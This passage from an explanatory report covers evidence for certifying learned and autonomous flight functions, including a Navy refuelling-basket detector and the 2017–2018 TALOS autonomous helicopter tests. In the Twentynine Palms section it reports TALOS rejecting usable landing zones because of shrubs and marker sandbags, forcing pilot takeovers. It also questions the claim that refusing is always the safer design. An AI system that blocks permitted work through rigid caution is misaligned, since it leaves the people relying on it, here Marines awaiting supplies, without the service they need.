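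The FAA's concern seems justified. Careful records were persuasive for conventional software because a reviewer could follow the reasoning from requirement to code, which she can't do with weights. But measuring the product instead is subject to the limits of testing. Guidance for airliners allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and by the 3/*t* rule, supporting that rate would take 300,000 hours without a failure. A large fleet could fly those hours, but not the 3 billion needed to support the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. Measurement therefore becomes impractical somewhere above level C, which is also where the draft standard stops.

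### What authorities have approved so far

The best-documented American case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs far more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so a bad one would have a minor effect, and the network is therefore at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how to show compliance.

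Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say this demonstrates that existing processes can certify machine learning. That is a slight overstatement, because the issue paper is an agreement about method, and they do not say that the FAA went on to certify the product. Level D also avoids the hardest problem, because at that level DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor a check of the code against low-level requirements. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) likewise proposes that low-criticality functions could use the existing rules.

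According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that in early 2026 the agency might certify an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft. There is no clear public confirmation that it did.

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance standard, comes closer to a safety-critical role. The FAA says machine learning produced the standard's risk models. Whether that makes ACAS X a learned function depends on the definition. Its designers computed the best advice for a very large number of simulated encounters and stored the results in tables. The standard version is not a neural network trained on examples. It advises pilots, who then fly the manoeuvre.

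As far as the public record shows, no authority had certified a neural network for a flight-critical role on a crewed aircraft by autumn 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence.

The Navy therefore has no finished civil standard to adopt for a refuelling network. Under MIL-STD-882E, the network would have a criticality index of 1, which calls for analysis of its design and code. If the experts decided that nobody could do that analysis meaningfully, they would have to record the risk as high and send it to a senior official. That official could learn from the records how the developer had built the network, but not how often it would miss the basket.

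## Data sets used to train and test a learned function

Engineers can estimate how often a network would miss the refuelling basket by showing it thousands of images in which the basket's position is known and counting its mistakes. Aviation has long used data sets in this way. The data set for the height-hold mode, for example, described a machine that already existed. Deleting half the records would have reduced what the experts knew about the mode without changing how it flew.

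Training images determine the network's weights, so deleting half of them would produce a different network. If none of them shows the basket at night, the network may fail at night, and that gap is a design fault, like a missing line of code. A reviewer therefore has to examine the training data as part of the design, and the test data as evidence of how well the design works. She needs to know whether the developer has described the conditions the network will meet, whether the images cover them, whether the labels are correct, and whether any test image influenced the training.

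The refuelling basket is a practical case for the Navy. Clement, Mottino and Costello report in *Development Life Cycle for Using a DNN* (2024) that the Office of Naval Research and NAVAIR have started a programme to develop autonomous refuelling.

### Describing the conditions and covering them

In *An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, Lyon (2022) planned how the Navy could produce certification evidence for a network used in aerial refueling. In his scenario, an uncrewed MQ-25 takes fuel from an F/A-18 fighter. The MQ-25's network has to find the refueling basket, the coupler inside it and the tip of the MQ-25's own probe.

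Lyon starts with the operational design domain, which he divides under six headings that the US road-safety regulator uses for driverless cars: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. Engineers then divide each heading into finer conditions, such as kinds of weather and light. Lyon wants the altitudes to overlap with those in the flight tests that any receiving aircraft must pass, so that the same flights can provide evidence for both.

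Once the conditions are on paper, a reviewer can count the images in each combination. Here is an invented set of 30,000 test images, sorted by light and by what lies behind the basket:

| Light | Clear sky | Cloud | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, sun behind the camera | 14,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Day, sun behind the basket | 2,400 | 600 | 0 |
| Dusk | 1,500 | 400 | 100 |
| Night | 1,700 | 300 | 0 |

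The data set has thousands of images with the sea behind the basket and 2,000 taken at night, but none of the basket against the sea at night, so it provides no direct evidence about that combination. A developer who checked one condition at a time could miss this gap. The 100 images at dusk over the sea provide little evidence, because even if the network gets them all right, its error rate there could be as high as 3 per cent.

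As with simulated landings, engineers can add images of rare and difficult conditions to find weaknesses, provided they correct for the increased frequency of those conditions when they estimate the error rate in service.

A reviewer should also ask which images the developer threw away. Lyon lists the usual steps in preparing a data set: recording video, extracting frames, selecting some of them, labelling, resizing, filtering and making altered copies. A developer who removes blurred frames because they are hard to label may remove the ones on which the network would fail.

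### Checking the labels

A label is the answer that goes with an image. For the basket, a person usually draws a box around it, and the network has to produce a matching box. Lyon compares the two with a measure called intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. He counts a detection as correct only if it scores at least 0.95.

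That is a strict standard. If the network's box has the right size but sits a distance *d* to one side of a box of width *w*, the score is

*(w − d) / (w + d)*

The Navy's basket is 27 inches across, so a score of 0.95 allows a sideways error of about 0.7 inches. If the basket is 40 pixels wide in the image, the box can be off by one pixel but not two. A person drawing the box by hand could easily be off by one pixel, which would leave no room for error by the network.

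Engineers can usually find random labelling mistakes by rechecking images where the network's output differs from the label. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the people who label the images always place the box an inch too low, the network learns to do the same, and a test set labelled by the same people does not reveal the error. To find it, engineers need another source for the true position, such as a motion-capture system, which uses several cameras to track markers on the basket.

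Simulated images avoid hand labelling because the program that draws them already has the basket's position. Inside GNSS's *Real-Time Automated Aerial Refueling with Stereo Vision* makes this point in favour of virtual tests, and adds that true positions are harder to determine in real ones. However, simulated images may not look enough like real ones. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a case study of a driverless train in which Schnitzer and colleagues treated wrong labels and this "reality gap" as separate safety concerns, each needing its own evidence. A developer who replaces real images with simulated ones avoids the labelling concern but then needs evidence about the reality gap.

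The reviewer also needs to know which kinds of error the network makes. Suppose 1,000 images each contain a basket, and the network reports 980 baskets, of which 970 are in the right place. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is about 99 per cent. Its recall, the share of real baskets it finds, is 97 per cent. An aircraft that fails to detect the basket can wait behind the tanker, but one that mistakes something else for the basket may steer towards the wrong object. Lyon warns that a developer who optimises a single overall score can overlook this difference.

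### Keeping test images out of training

A network can do well on its training images without having learned anything that helps with new ones, so developers hold back some images for testing. If they shuffle all the frames from a video and hold back a fifth, nearly every test frame will have an almost identical neighbour in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. Putting all the frames from a flight in the same set prevents this. Developers also need to split the data before they create flipped or recoloured copies, or a copy of a training image may end up in the test set.

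Repeated testing can make a test set unreliable even if no test image enters the training set. A network with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 independent images all right by luck. If the developers try 20 equally poor versions and keep the best, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score could be as high as 64 per cent. The reviewer needs to know how many versions the developers tried on the test set, and ideally someone outside the development team would keep a final set that the developers have never seen.

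### How many images are enough

By the 3/*t* rule, with images in place of hours, about 30,000 independent images without an error support an error rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The required number rises quickly if the test finds mistakes:

| Errors in the test | Images needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

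If the developers fix the network after an error, they should test the new version on new images.

An error rate per image is also different from a failure rate per refuelling. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would take 3,000 during a 100-second approach. At one error in 10,000 frames, the network would average 0.3 errors per approach. If the errors affected single frames scattered at random, the software could ignore a position that disagreed with those just before and after it. If they came in runs of 60 frames, the aircraft would have a wrong position for two seconds at a time, though only about one approach in 200 would contain such a run. The reviewer therefore needs to know how the errors are grouped as well as the error rate, which is the same in both cases.

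#### Frames from the same approach

A camera running at 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes. Ten approaches to a tanker would supply that many, but all the frames from one approach show the same sun, cloud, tanker and basket. If the network processes one frame correctly, it will probably process the next correctly for the same reasons.

Statisticians describe this dependence with a number, *ρ*. It is 0 if the result on one frame reveals nothing about the others from the same approach, and 1 if the network always gets a whole approach right or wrong. With *n* frames in total and *m* in each approach, the effective number of independent frames is roughly

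*n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]*

For ten approaches of 3,000 frames each, without an error, this gives:

| *ρ* | Effective number of frames | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 970 | 1 in 320 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 1 | 10 | About 1 in 4 |

Even weak dependence between frames removes most of the apparent evidence. If *ρ* is 0.1, ten approaches can never provide the equivalent of more than 100 independent frames, so a faster camera would hardly help. Engineers could keep one frame a second, discarding 97 per cent of the video, and still have the equivalent of 92 independent frames. Reaching 30,000 would take about 3,000 approaches, and possibly more, because approaches on the same day also share weather and equipment.

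The formula is only approximate for rare errors, and *ρ* is hard to measure. A test without errors gives engineers no data on how errors cluster, so they have to estimate *ρ* from something else, such as how an earlier version failed. A cautious reviewer could count each approach as one trial. She would then learn little about individual frames, but she could make a defensible claim about approaches, which matter more to the tanker's crew.

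Lyon proposes a cheap way to collect video from many different flights. The Navy could install the camera on crewed aircraft that already refuel in the air and let the network run in the background, without control over the aircraft. The main extra cost would be installing the cameras. Engineers would have to label the video after each flight because nobody can label it in real time. However, a few frames from each of a thousand flights would be much better evidence than every frame from ten flights.

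### What the basket studies measured

In an essay published by Purdue University, Parry, Costello and colleagues describe how to plan the tests using dendritic analysis, which divides one critical question into branches until each ends in something engineers can measure. For refuelling, the critical question might be whether the aircraft can connect safely. The question on one branch could be whether the camera system finds the basket, and on a smaller branch, how far the calculated centre is from the true centre. Answering that last question requires a record of both positions and the time of each.

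Parry and colleagues also adapted the road-safety regulator's scheme for describing a design domain. They demonstrated the framework on data from the US Naval Academy and a network trained by the company Roboflow, and concluded that it gives testers a repeatable way to plan an evaluation. This is a useful result about the method, but it is not an estimate of how often an aircraft would miss the basket.

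In laboratory work on the task, the Academy has used a probe and basket representative of those in the fleet, with a camera at the base of the probe. Researchers compared the network's position estimates with measurements from a motion-capture system and judged the errors small enough for the estimates to help steer an aircraft. The network also recognised the basket against realistic backgrounds outside the laboratory.

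In a newer experiment, Ryan Lowe and colleagues used a single camera to estimate distances between aircraft components, again with motion capture as the reference. According to the University of Maryland's *Aircraft May Refuel Themselves*, published in June 2026, the average error was near zero between 5 and 17 feet, and errors stayed under ten inches at distances of up to 45 feet. Ten inches is less than 2 per cent of 45 feet. But an average near zero can include large errors in opposite directions, so a certifier would also want to see the largest errors. She would need the sideways errors too, because they determine whether the probe enters the basket.

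The sources of images vary widely. *Real-Time Navigation for Drogue-Type Autonomous Aerial Refueling Using Vision-Based Deep Learning Detection* (2021) describes a network trained on 8,746 images of a mock basket to find eight beacons. Miller, Mccormick and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Neural Network Approach for Drogue Detection Using Laboratory-Chroma Key Images*, placed refuelling equipment in front of a green screen, which lets developers replace the background with any scene. This makes it easy to fill empty cells in a coverage table, though the light on the basket may still be laboratory light when the new background is a sunset.

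Simulation gives developers even more control. In *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026), a simulated F-14 approaches a tanker that flies straight and level in calm air, while random forces make the basket swing. The training images vary the distance, the sideways and vertical offset, and the attitude of the receiving aircraft. The developers then flipped, shifted, scaled and recoloured the images. These changes train the network on many viewing angles, but they cannot replace images of rain on the lens or glare from a low sun.

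Together, the studies are good evidence that a camera and a network can locate a basket under favourable conditions. Costello worked on several of them, so they are not fully independent of one another. None of the published figures comes close to supporting an error rate of one in 10,000 across a full design domain.

### When the world departs from the data

A change of distribution occurs when the images a learned function receives in service differ from those in its test set, either because familiar conditions appear in new proportions or because something looks different.

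Engineers can correct for new proportions if they know the error rate in each condition. Suppose a network makes one error in 10,000 images by day and one in 100 at dusk. In a test set with 1 per cent dusk images, its overall rate is

*0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002*

or about 2 in 10,000. If the Navy then flies half its refuellings at dusk, the rate rises to about 50 in 10,000, although nobody has changed the network. The correction works only for conditions that engineers have measured. It cannot help if a supplier changes the shape of the basket or salt clouds the lens.

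An experiment at the Naval Air Warfare Center shows how abruptly performance can fall. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) were working towards software that tracks aircraft on a carrier's deck, but first tried their ideas on small images of digits. They trained a network on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It recognised every digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, slightly outside its training range, but only 22 per cent of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Guessing would have scored about 10 per cent. Tests limited to the small rotations would not have revealed this fall.

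#### Detecting unfamiliar images

A system can also check whether an image resembles its training data. Goodman and colleagues did this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. The network usually rebuilds an image well if it resembles the training data and badly if it doesn't, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image indicates how unfamiliar the image is. In the experiment, this difference grew as the digits were rotated further outside the training range.

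This is encouraging, but digits are much simpler than a camera's view of a basket in flight. Developers would also have to choose how large a difference should raise an alarm. Suppose the detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and 1 per cent of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 images, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 999 of the rest, so about nine alarms in ten would be false. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm would occur roughly every three seconds. Developers could make the aircraft wait for several alarms in a row, but it would then react later to a real problem.

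The network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly. It recognised all the digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, although they were outside the training range. It can also misread a familiar image, and a detector of unfamiliar images may then give no warning. Goodman and colleagues point out that software cannot measure its own accuracy in service, because live images have no labels. They used measures of trust in the answers instead, and found that the network's confidence tended to fall along with its accuracy.

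Operators can look for slower changes by comparing recent images and outputs with those from the original tests, a practice called drift monitoring. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* includes drift monitoring among the evidence that learned functions need after they enter service. If a lens is getting scratched, the average sharpness of the images might decline over several months, and engineers could replace the lens before the network starts to fail. They could also retrain the network, but in the digit experiment retraining helped when the images changed slowly and not when they changed quickly. On an aircraft, retraining would also create a new configuration for the experts to review.

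### Conditions that nobody listed

Engineers usually test a detector on strange images they have collected or invented. A score of 95 per cent describes its performance on those images, and it may do much worse on something they never imagined. The coverage table has the same weakness. A reviewer can see from it that the data contain no images of the basket against the sea at night, because someone included "night" and "sea" in the table. If nobody thought of the fuel that might spray across the lens when a probe disconnects, the table will have no empty cell to show that those images are missing.

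Lyon accepts that no test programme can remove this risk. He imagines a network that completes every test and receives a permanent clearance, then fails to recognise the basket on its first day with the fleet, for reasons the person monitoring it cannot see. He compares it to a student pilot who passes the course and fails to refuel on the first day of deployment. Flight instructors routinely accept that risk, but Lyon expects the judgement to be new to NAVAIR. With more images, its experts could better estimate the error rate in the conditions on their list, but they could not determine from those images whether the list was complete.

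## Flight tests: the autonomous helicopter landings of 2017 and 2018

Developers can discover conditions missing from their list by flying a system in places they did not prepare. A well-documented US Navy example is a helicopter that chose its own landing spots.

The Office of Naval Research funded the helicopter under the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS) programme. A Marine on the ground would order supplies from a tablet, and the helicopter would deliver them without a pilot's help. The builder, Aurora Flight Sciences, finished the five-year programme with a demonstration on 13 December 2017, according to AINonline's *Aurora Proves An Autonomous Huey Can Work; U.S. Marines Testing Next* (2017). The U.S. Naval Institute's *Autonomous Flight System Changes Game* reported that a Marine with 15 minutes of training operated the helicopter successfully during test flights.

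Aurora added sensors and a decision-making program called TALOS to a UH-1H helicopter, widely known as the Huey. The FAA gave the aircraft an experimental certificate on condition that every flight carried a helicopter aircraft commander, a pilot fully qualified to take charge of the aircraft. This safety pilot monitored TALOS's decisions and could take control at any time.

In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu later examined the data from 21 of these flights to find out whether the Navy's existing test methods could support a flight clearance for a machine that makes a pilot's decisions. They treated the Virginia flights as a developmental test and the later California flights as an operational test.

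### Developmental and operational test

In a developmental test, test pilots fly under controlled conditions to find out whether a system meets the requirements in its contract. For example, an aircraft might pass only if it reaches 300 knots in level flight at 10,000 feet. Test pilots also extend the flight limits in steps, comparing each result with predictions from simulations or wind tunnels.

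In an operational test, crews like those in the fleet use the system under realistic conditions, and the test team judges whether it is suitable for its mission. A developmental test of the height-hold mode might measure how far the helicopter strays from the chosen height. In an operational test, the team might judge whether a tired crew can use the mode while searching for a survivor at night, which is largely a matter of opinion.

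A system can meet its contract and still be unsuitable if the contract left out something the mission needs. Costello and colleagues give this as one reason US federal law requires only operational testing.

Test pilots sort the faults they find into three grades. A Part 1 deficiency could prevent the mission or cause a major accident, and developers normally fix it before operational testing begins. People can work around a Part 2 deficiency, perhaps by pressing extra buttons. A Part 3 deficiency is a nuisance. These grades don't suit autonomous aircraft well, because a fault that a pilot can work around may be much more serious when there is no pilot.

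### The SWEEP check

Before landing on unprepared ground, Navy and Marine helicopter pilots go through a check called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. A pilot typically begins it about 200 feet above the landing zone and keeps checking until touchdown. TALOS checked four of the six items.

| Item | What the pilot judges | What TALOS did |
|---|---|---|
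| Size | Whether the helicopter fits, and which objects in the zone are a threat | Looked for a landing circle of 10 metres' radius, with another 10 metres clear of obstacles around it |
| Slope | Whether the ground is level enough | Estimated the slope and accepted less than 3 degrees, though the UH-1 can land on 6 |
| Wind | Whether the wind is within limits, all the way down | Estimated the wind until 50 feet above the ground, then used that estimate for the landing |
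| Elevation | How much the altitude of the zone reduces engine performance | Not evaluated |
| Escape route | How to leave if the landing becomes unsafe | Planned a route before each approach and flew it if the zone became unsafe |
| Power | Whether the engine has enough power to spare | Not evaluated, but every test site left a margin above 5 per cent |

Slopes and obstacles are dangerous because they can make one of the helicopter's two skids touch the ground well before the other, and the aircraft can then pivot around that skid and tip over. Pilots find slope the hardest item to judge from the air, so a sensor might judge it better than a person.

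TALOS measured the landing zone with lidar, which sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from their reflections. It turned the measurements into a coloured map. Green areas were safe to land on, red areas contained an object, orange areas were too close to one, and blue or purple areas were too steep or rough. Other colours showed where TALOS did not yet have enough data to rule out an object of a given size. The map became more complete as the helicopter approached.

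TALOS planned escape routes using a method called a rapidly exploring random tree. The program picks random points in the surrounding space and connects each to the nearest part of a growing network if no obstacle lies between them. Eventually a branch reaches the place where the helicopter can wait. The version in TALOS also reworks the network to find shorter routes, and it finds better ones if it has time to try more points.

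TALOS stopped updating its wind estimate for the last 50 feet, which left an important gap in the wind check. Costello notes in his dissertation that wind often shifts near the ground, and that pilots must keep evaluating it during the approach.

The flights also provide no evidence about how TALOS would handle high ground or a shortage of power. Costello and colleagues think a power limit would be simple to add. The rule itself may be simple, but the software would also need reliable data about the engine's condition.

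### The flights at Quantico

The six flights at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, took place between 11 December 2017 and 24 January 2018. The test team placed hard plastic equipment cases in the landing zone so that TALOS had to find a clear spot among them. On five of the flights, someone drove a golf cart into the zone as the helicopter approached. TALOS had to detect the cart, abandon the landing and fly its escape route.

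Costello and colleagues decided that TALOS would pass if it made at least 25 autonomous landings without a safety problem and the safety pilot never had to stop an approach because TALOS had broken a requirement. TALOS made 33 landings and met both conditions. It also responded correctly to the golf cart on all five flights. Costello and colleagues concluded that it would have passed a developmental test and moved on to an operational one.

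By the 3/*t* rule, 33 landings without a failure give an upper bound of 3/33, or about 9 per cent, on the failure rate per landing at 95 per cent confidence. The pass mark of 25 was weaker still. A helicopter that crashed in one landing out of 20 would have a 28 per cent chance of making 25 landings in a row without a crash:

*0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28*

The landings were also similar to one another, so even the 9 per cent figure depends on treating them as more independent than they were.

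#### Landings the safety pilot took over

On the first flight, TALOS chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. The safety pilot took control both times and picked somewhere better. Neither case counted as a failure, because both spots met every written requirement.

If those two choices counted as failures and were not among the 33 successful landings, the result would be 2 failures in 35 attempts, and the upper bound would be about 17 per cent, nearly twice as high. The requirements covered objects in the landing zone but evidently didn't cover nearby roads and people well enough.

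TALOS chose the spots near the road and the people because it stopped looking once it found a spot that met its requirements. Costello and colleagues graded this as a Part 2 deficiency and recommended adding a cost function, a formula that scores each acceptable spot so the software can choose the best.

Here is a simple, invented version:

*cost = distance from the Marines in metres + 10 × slope in degrees*

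Suppose the first acceptable spot is 60 metres from the Marines on a slope of 2.5 degrees, and another is 30 metres away on a slope of 1 degree. TALOS as flown would take the first spot. A program with the cost function would score the two spots 85 and 40 and take the second, because its score is lower. But somebody would have to decide that each degree of slope counts as much as 10 metres of walking, and the formula would need another term to account for people near the landing spot.

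The other Part 2 deficiency was that the helicopter strayed outside its planned path on one escape route, because TALOS had not properly allowed for how the aircraft manoeuvres. It completed the escape safely. However, checking a path for obstacles shows only that the path itself is clear, so an aircraft that leaves it may meet an obstacle.

The two Part 3 deficiencies were uneven landings, apparently because the cargo load kept changing, and inconsistent hovering and landing in 14-knot wind gusting to 19.

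#### Two flights towards trees

Costello's dissertation describes two more serious events, which the shorter study leaves out. On 12 December, the helicopter was leaving a simulated forward base when it flew close to some trees whose height TALOS had misjudged. The safety pilot took control until the helicopter was past them. On 23 January, TALOS planned a take-off route through trees, and the safety pilot intervened again. Costello writes that there would have been an accident on 23 January without the safety pilot.

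The lidar had detected the trees quickly, but TALOS then had to add them to its height map and plan a way around them, which took seconds. The delay was most dangerous when the helicopter turned while hovering, because obstacles that had been outside the lidar's field of view could suddenly be in the helicopter's path. The developers made TALOS wait longer at take-off, and the problem did not recur.

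The study counts both flights as clean because the trees were not part of the landing task. This is reasonable for a study of landings, but a flight clearance has to cover the whole aircraft. The problem may also matter for landings, because a helicopter that abandons an approach has to turn and climb away from the zone, probably using the same map and planning software. The 33 landings without a safety violation are therefore weak evidence that the helicopter could have flown safely without a pilot.

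### The flights at Twentynine Palms

The demonstrations impressed senior Marine officers, who asked whether the helicopter could supply troops during an exercise. Aurora took it to the Marine base at Twentynine Palms, in the California desert, for 15 flights between 29 April and 23 May 2018. Aurora used the first five mainly to learn how the system behaved there, and the other ten supported the exercise.

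Marines chose the landing zones, and nobody had cleared the brush. Costello and colleagues now evaluated TALOS by asking whether the safety pilot agreed with its decisions about size, slope, obstacles and landing spot, and with how it abandoned approaches. They had previously compared it with the contract's requirements.

The paper reports 46 autonomous landings, but the rows of its table add up to 47. It also describes flight 59F125, which is not in the table. This number may be a misprint for 59F124, whose row records disagreements about size and obstacles that match the description. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusions.

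#### What went well

On 8 May, TALOS completed its first full mission to resupply Marines in the field. Aurora Flight Sciences' announcement, *AACUS Makes First Operational Cargo Delivery to US Marines* (2018), lists a 520-pound load that included water, petrol, meals, communications equipment and a packed cooler to represent urgent supplies such as blood.

TALOS also coped well with brownout, in which dust stirred up by the rotor hides the ground from the crew. Aurora and the Office of Naval Research had worried that the lidar would not penetrate the dust and that TALOS would abandon landings unnecessarily. On 15 May, it landed in what the safety pilot considered a full brownout.

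The brownout landing is useful evidence because the dust was real. It also suggests that an autonomous system could outperform a pilot in some conditions. But one success is weak evidence of reliability, since even a system that failed 95 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on a single attempt.

#### Shrubs and sandbags

The brush caused trouble on the first flight. TALOS examined four landing zones and accepted only two. The safety pilot thought the UH-1 could have landed in places TALOS refused, though this would have taken careful judgement and crew coordination.

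TALOS treated anything 11 inches high as an obstacle. Many of the objects it detected were small shrubs or tumbleweeds that a qualified pilot would have ignored, because the air from the rotor would blow them aside. TALOS also required 20 metres clear of obstacles in every direction, while the UH-1's rotor extends about 7.4 metres from its centre. The required clear circle has more than seven times the area that the rotor sweeps.

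On another flight, Marines in the desert needed water. TALOS had difficulty finding an acceptable landing spot among the plants, so the safety pilot landed the helicopter himself.

On 14 May, TALOS was supposed to land on a dirt runway, where the helicopter would deliver supplies and refuel. The Marines had put out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, which is standard practice. TALOS detected the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot. The safety pilot took over and landed in the right place.

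TALOS had measured the sandbags correctly, so a more accurate lidar would not have helped. TALOS lacked the information that people had put them there as a signal.

The table of results understates how often TALOS and the safety pilot disagreed. It marks disagreements on only two of the 15 flights, and none on the first, when TALOS rejected zones the pilot thought usable. The table shows whether the pilot approved of the zones TALOS selected, so it can miss a good zone that TALOS rejected.

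### A safety finding or a usefulness finding

Costello and colleagues found that TALOS stayed within its programmed limits at Twentynine Palms and that none of its decisions there would have created an unsafe condition. They still judged it neither effective nor suitable for the landing mission. They showed the results to senior naval officers whose job includes deciding when pilots are ready to command a helicopter. The officers all agreed that TALOS did not meet their standard for making decisions that the Navy reserves for qualified pilots.

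TALOS could accept an unsafe landing zone or reject a safe one. The first mistake can destroy the helicopter, while the second usually means that supplies don't arrive. At Twentynine Palms, TALOS repeatedly rejected safe zones, and the study records no clear case of it accepting an unsafe one there. This suggests that the verdict was mainly about usefulness rather than safety.

Refusing a doubtful landing can be good judgement, and a commanding officer would probably prefer a cautious new pilot to one who landed on rocks. This is a fair defence of the safety margin, but TALOS refused zones because it applied a fixed limit, not because it recognised that it was unsure about them. At Quantico, the same approach led it to accept a spot too close to people.

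Refusing to land also isn't always safe. A helicopter with little fuel or a failing engine may have to come down somewhere, and a system that rejects every patch of scrub could leave it with no acceptable landing site. Marines who run out of water are in danger too, though this would not appear in the helicopter's accident record.

#### The cost of a smaller margin

Relaxing the limits would let TALOS accept more usable landing zones, but it would weaken the safety evidence. In an invented example with 100 zones, 30 contain nothing taller than 11 inches, 60 have soft shrubs between 11 and 18 inches high, and ten have rocks of the same height. With an 11-inch limit, TALOS would accept the first 30 but reject the 60 with shrubs, which a pilot would use. Raising the limit to 18 inches would make it accept all 100, including the ten with rocks.

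No height limit can solve this, because the rocks and shrubs are equally tall. Costello and colleagues point out that a thin bush may be acceptable when a small rock is not, so the system has to tell them apart. They suggest better sensors and training on a suitable set of images.

That would make the obstacle check a learned function, with all the difficulties of labels, coverage and unfamiliar images. The earlier landings would provide little support for it, because TALOS made them with a wide safety margin and a simple rule for obstacles. They don't show how often a system with a smaller margin and an image classifier would land on a rock.

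#### What this means for a clearance

Because NAVAIR treats airworthiness separately from performance, a helicopter that is overly sensitive to shrubs could in principle still receive a clearance limited to landings on cleared ground. The Quantico landings would be relevant evidence, but the Navy would need many more and would have to resolve the tree problem.

Costello and colleagues partly accept this. They think officials could clear autonomous behaviour within limits based on SWEEP, which Costello has also written as a formal specification. But they want a demonstration that the system can cope with off-nominal conditions before it takes on tasks that require a pilot's judgement. The evidence supports their negative verdict on replacing the pilot for the full mission, but that verdict does not rule out a narrower clearance.

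### Requirements and judgement

Each problem at Twentynine Palms looks easy to turn into a requirement once somebody has seen it. Developers could program the software to recognise sandbags, ignore tumbleweeds and keep away from roads. The officers wanted confidence that the system would also cope with problems that nobody had yet written down.

On one flight at Quantico, the safety pilot took control to land closer to senior Marine officers who were waiting to look at the helicopter. The spot TALOS had chosen was valid, but the software had no information about the visitors, and the team could not change the programmed landing point between flights. Nothing about this was dangerous, but it shows that a pilot uses knowledge about the purpose of a flight that may not appear in any requirement.

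Aircraft handling once posed a similar problem. Costello and colleagues recall that designers in the 1920s and 1930s doubted they could write objective standards for something so subjective. Test pilots now rate handling numerically on the Cooper-Harper scale. In his dissertation, Costello uses this history to argue for objective measures of whether an autonomous system understands its surroundings well enough to act.

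The comparison is encouraging but has limits. A test pilot can repeat a manoeuvre and rate how hard it was to fly. A test of how a system handles surprises is harder to repeat, because a sandbag marker stops being a surprise once the developers know about it. Testers could keep a set of unusual landing zones secret, much as an outside organisation might keep test images from developers, but they would still be testing only the surprises they had thought of.

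### How much weight the study can bear

In a retrospective study, Costello and colleagues applied the labels "developmental" and "operational" to flights that others had planned for other reasons. The Quantico flights were mostly rehearsals, demonstrations and a technology assessment. The California flights supported a Marine Corps logistics experiment (Jewell, 2019, *Autonomy Experimentation in an Operationally Relevant Scenario*). Neither series was a formal test for a clearance.

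Costello and colleagues also chose the pass mark of 25 landings themselves, and they describe it as a nominal value rather than deriving it from an acceptable accident rate. The Quantico result would have fallen far short of a stricter mark, such as 300 landings without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 per cent.

The same experimental test pilot was the safety pilot on every flight. His opinion was the standard for the operational test, and no other pilots assessed the same landing zones. Qualified pilots might disagree about how much brush is acceptable, and without knowing how often they do, we can't tell how unusual TALOS's choices were. But a committee of flight-test experts reviewed the data and reached the conclusions, which reduces the dependence on one person. Jewell, who co-wrote the study, was also a test pilot for Aurora, the company that built the system. An employee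 might be expected to favour the company's product, so his co-authorship of a negative verdict makes bias against TALOS less likely.

TALOS was a technology demonstrator that Aurora never intended for service. Its large safety margin was sensible for a demonstration with people aboard, and a product designed for the desert might have handled shrubs better. The results therefore show the limits of this program and its requirements, but they can't establish what autonomous landing systems in general can do.

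After consulting military certification officials, Costello and colleagues concluded that NAVAIR would not grant TALOS a clearance for the mission. This was an informed prediction rather than a formal rejection, because nobody had submitted the system for a decision.

The study is stronger as a trial of the test methods. The controlled flights showed that TALOS could meet its contract, and the realistic ones revealed needs that the contract did not cover. But these needs emerged only at the flight-test stage, when, as Costello and colleagues note, developers find it extremely difficult to correct a system and still meet their deadlines.

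### Later flight tests

No later programme appears to have published a comparable account of an autonomous helicopter's landings, refusals and interventions under realistic conditions. The closest recent work is *Flight Test Evaluation of Autonomous Descending-Decelerating Precision Point-in-Space Approach to the Ground* (Fettrow, Patterson and colleagues, 2025), which instead tested an experimental Black Hawk following a planned path down to a set point on the ground. The helicopter can fly with or without a pilot's control. Pilots first flew the procedures by hand, at an angle of 12 degrees with a 20-knot tailwind, to make sure they were safe.

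These flights can show how accurately a helicopter follows a difficult approach. But a person had already chosen the landing spot, so the task was closer to the MQ-8's automatic landing than to TALOS's search for a clear spot.

A Canadian project has a full-scale helicopter that flies autonomously under a pilot's supervision. *The Canadian Vertical Lift Autonomy Demonstration Project* (Gowanlock, Comeau and colleagues, 2024) presents ideas for designing such aircraft, including software that acts as a competent co-pilot. The supervising pilot remains on board, so the design keeps the human judgement that TALOS could not replace.

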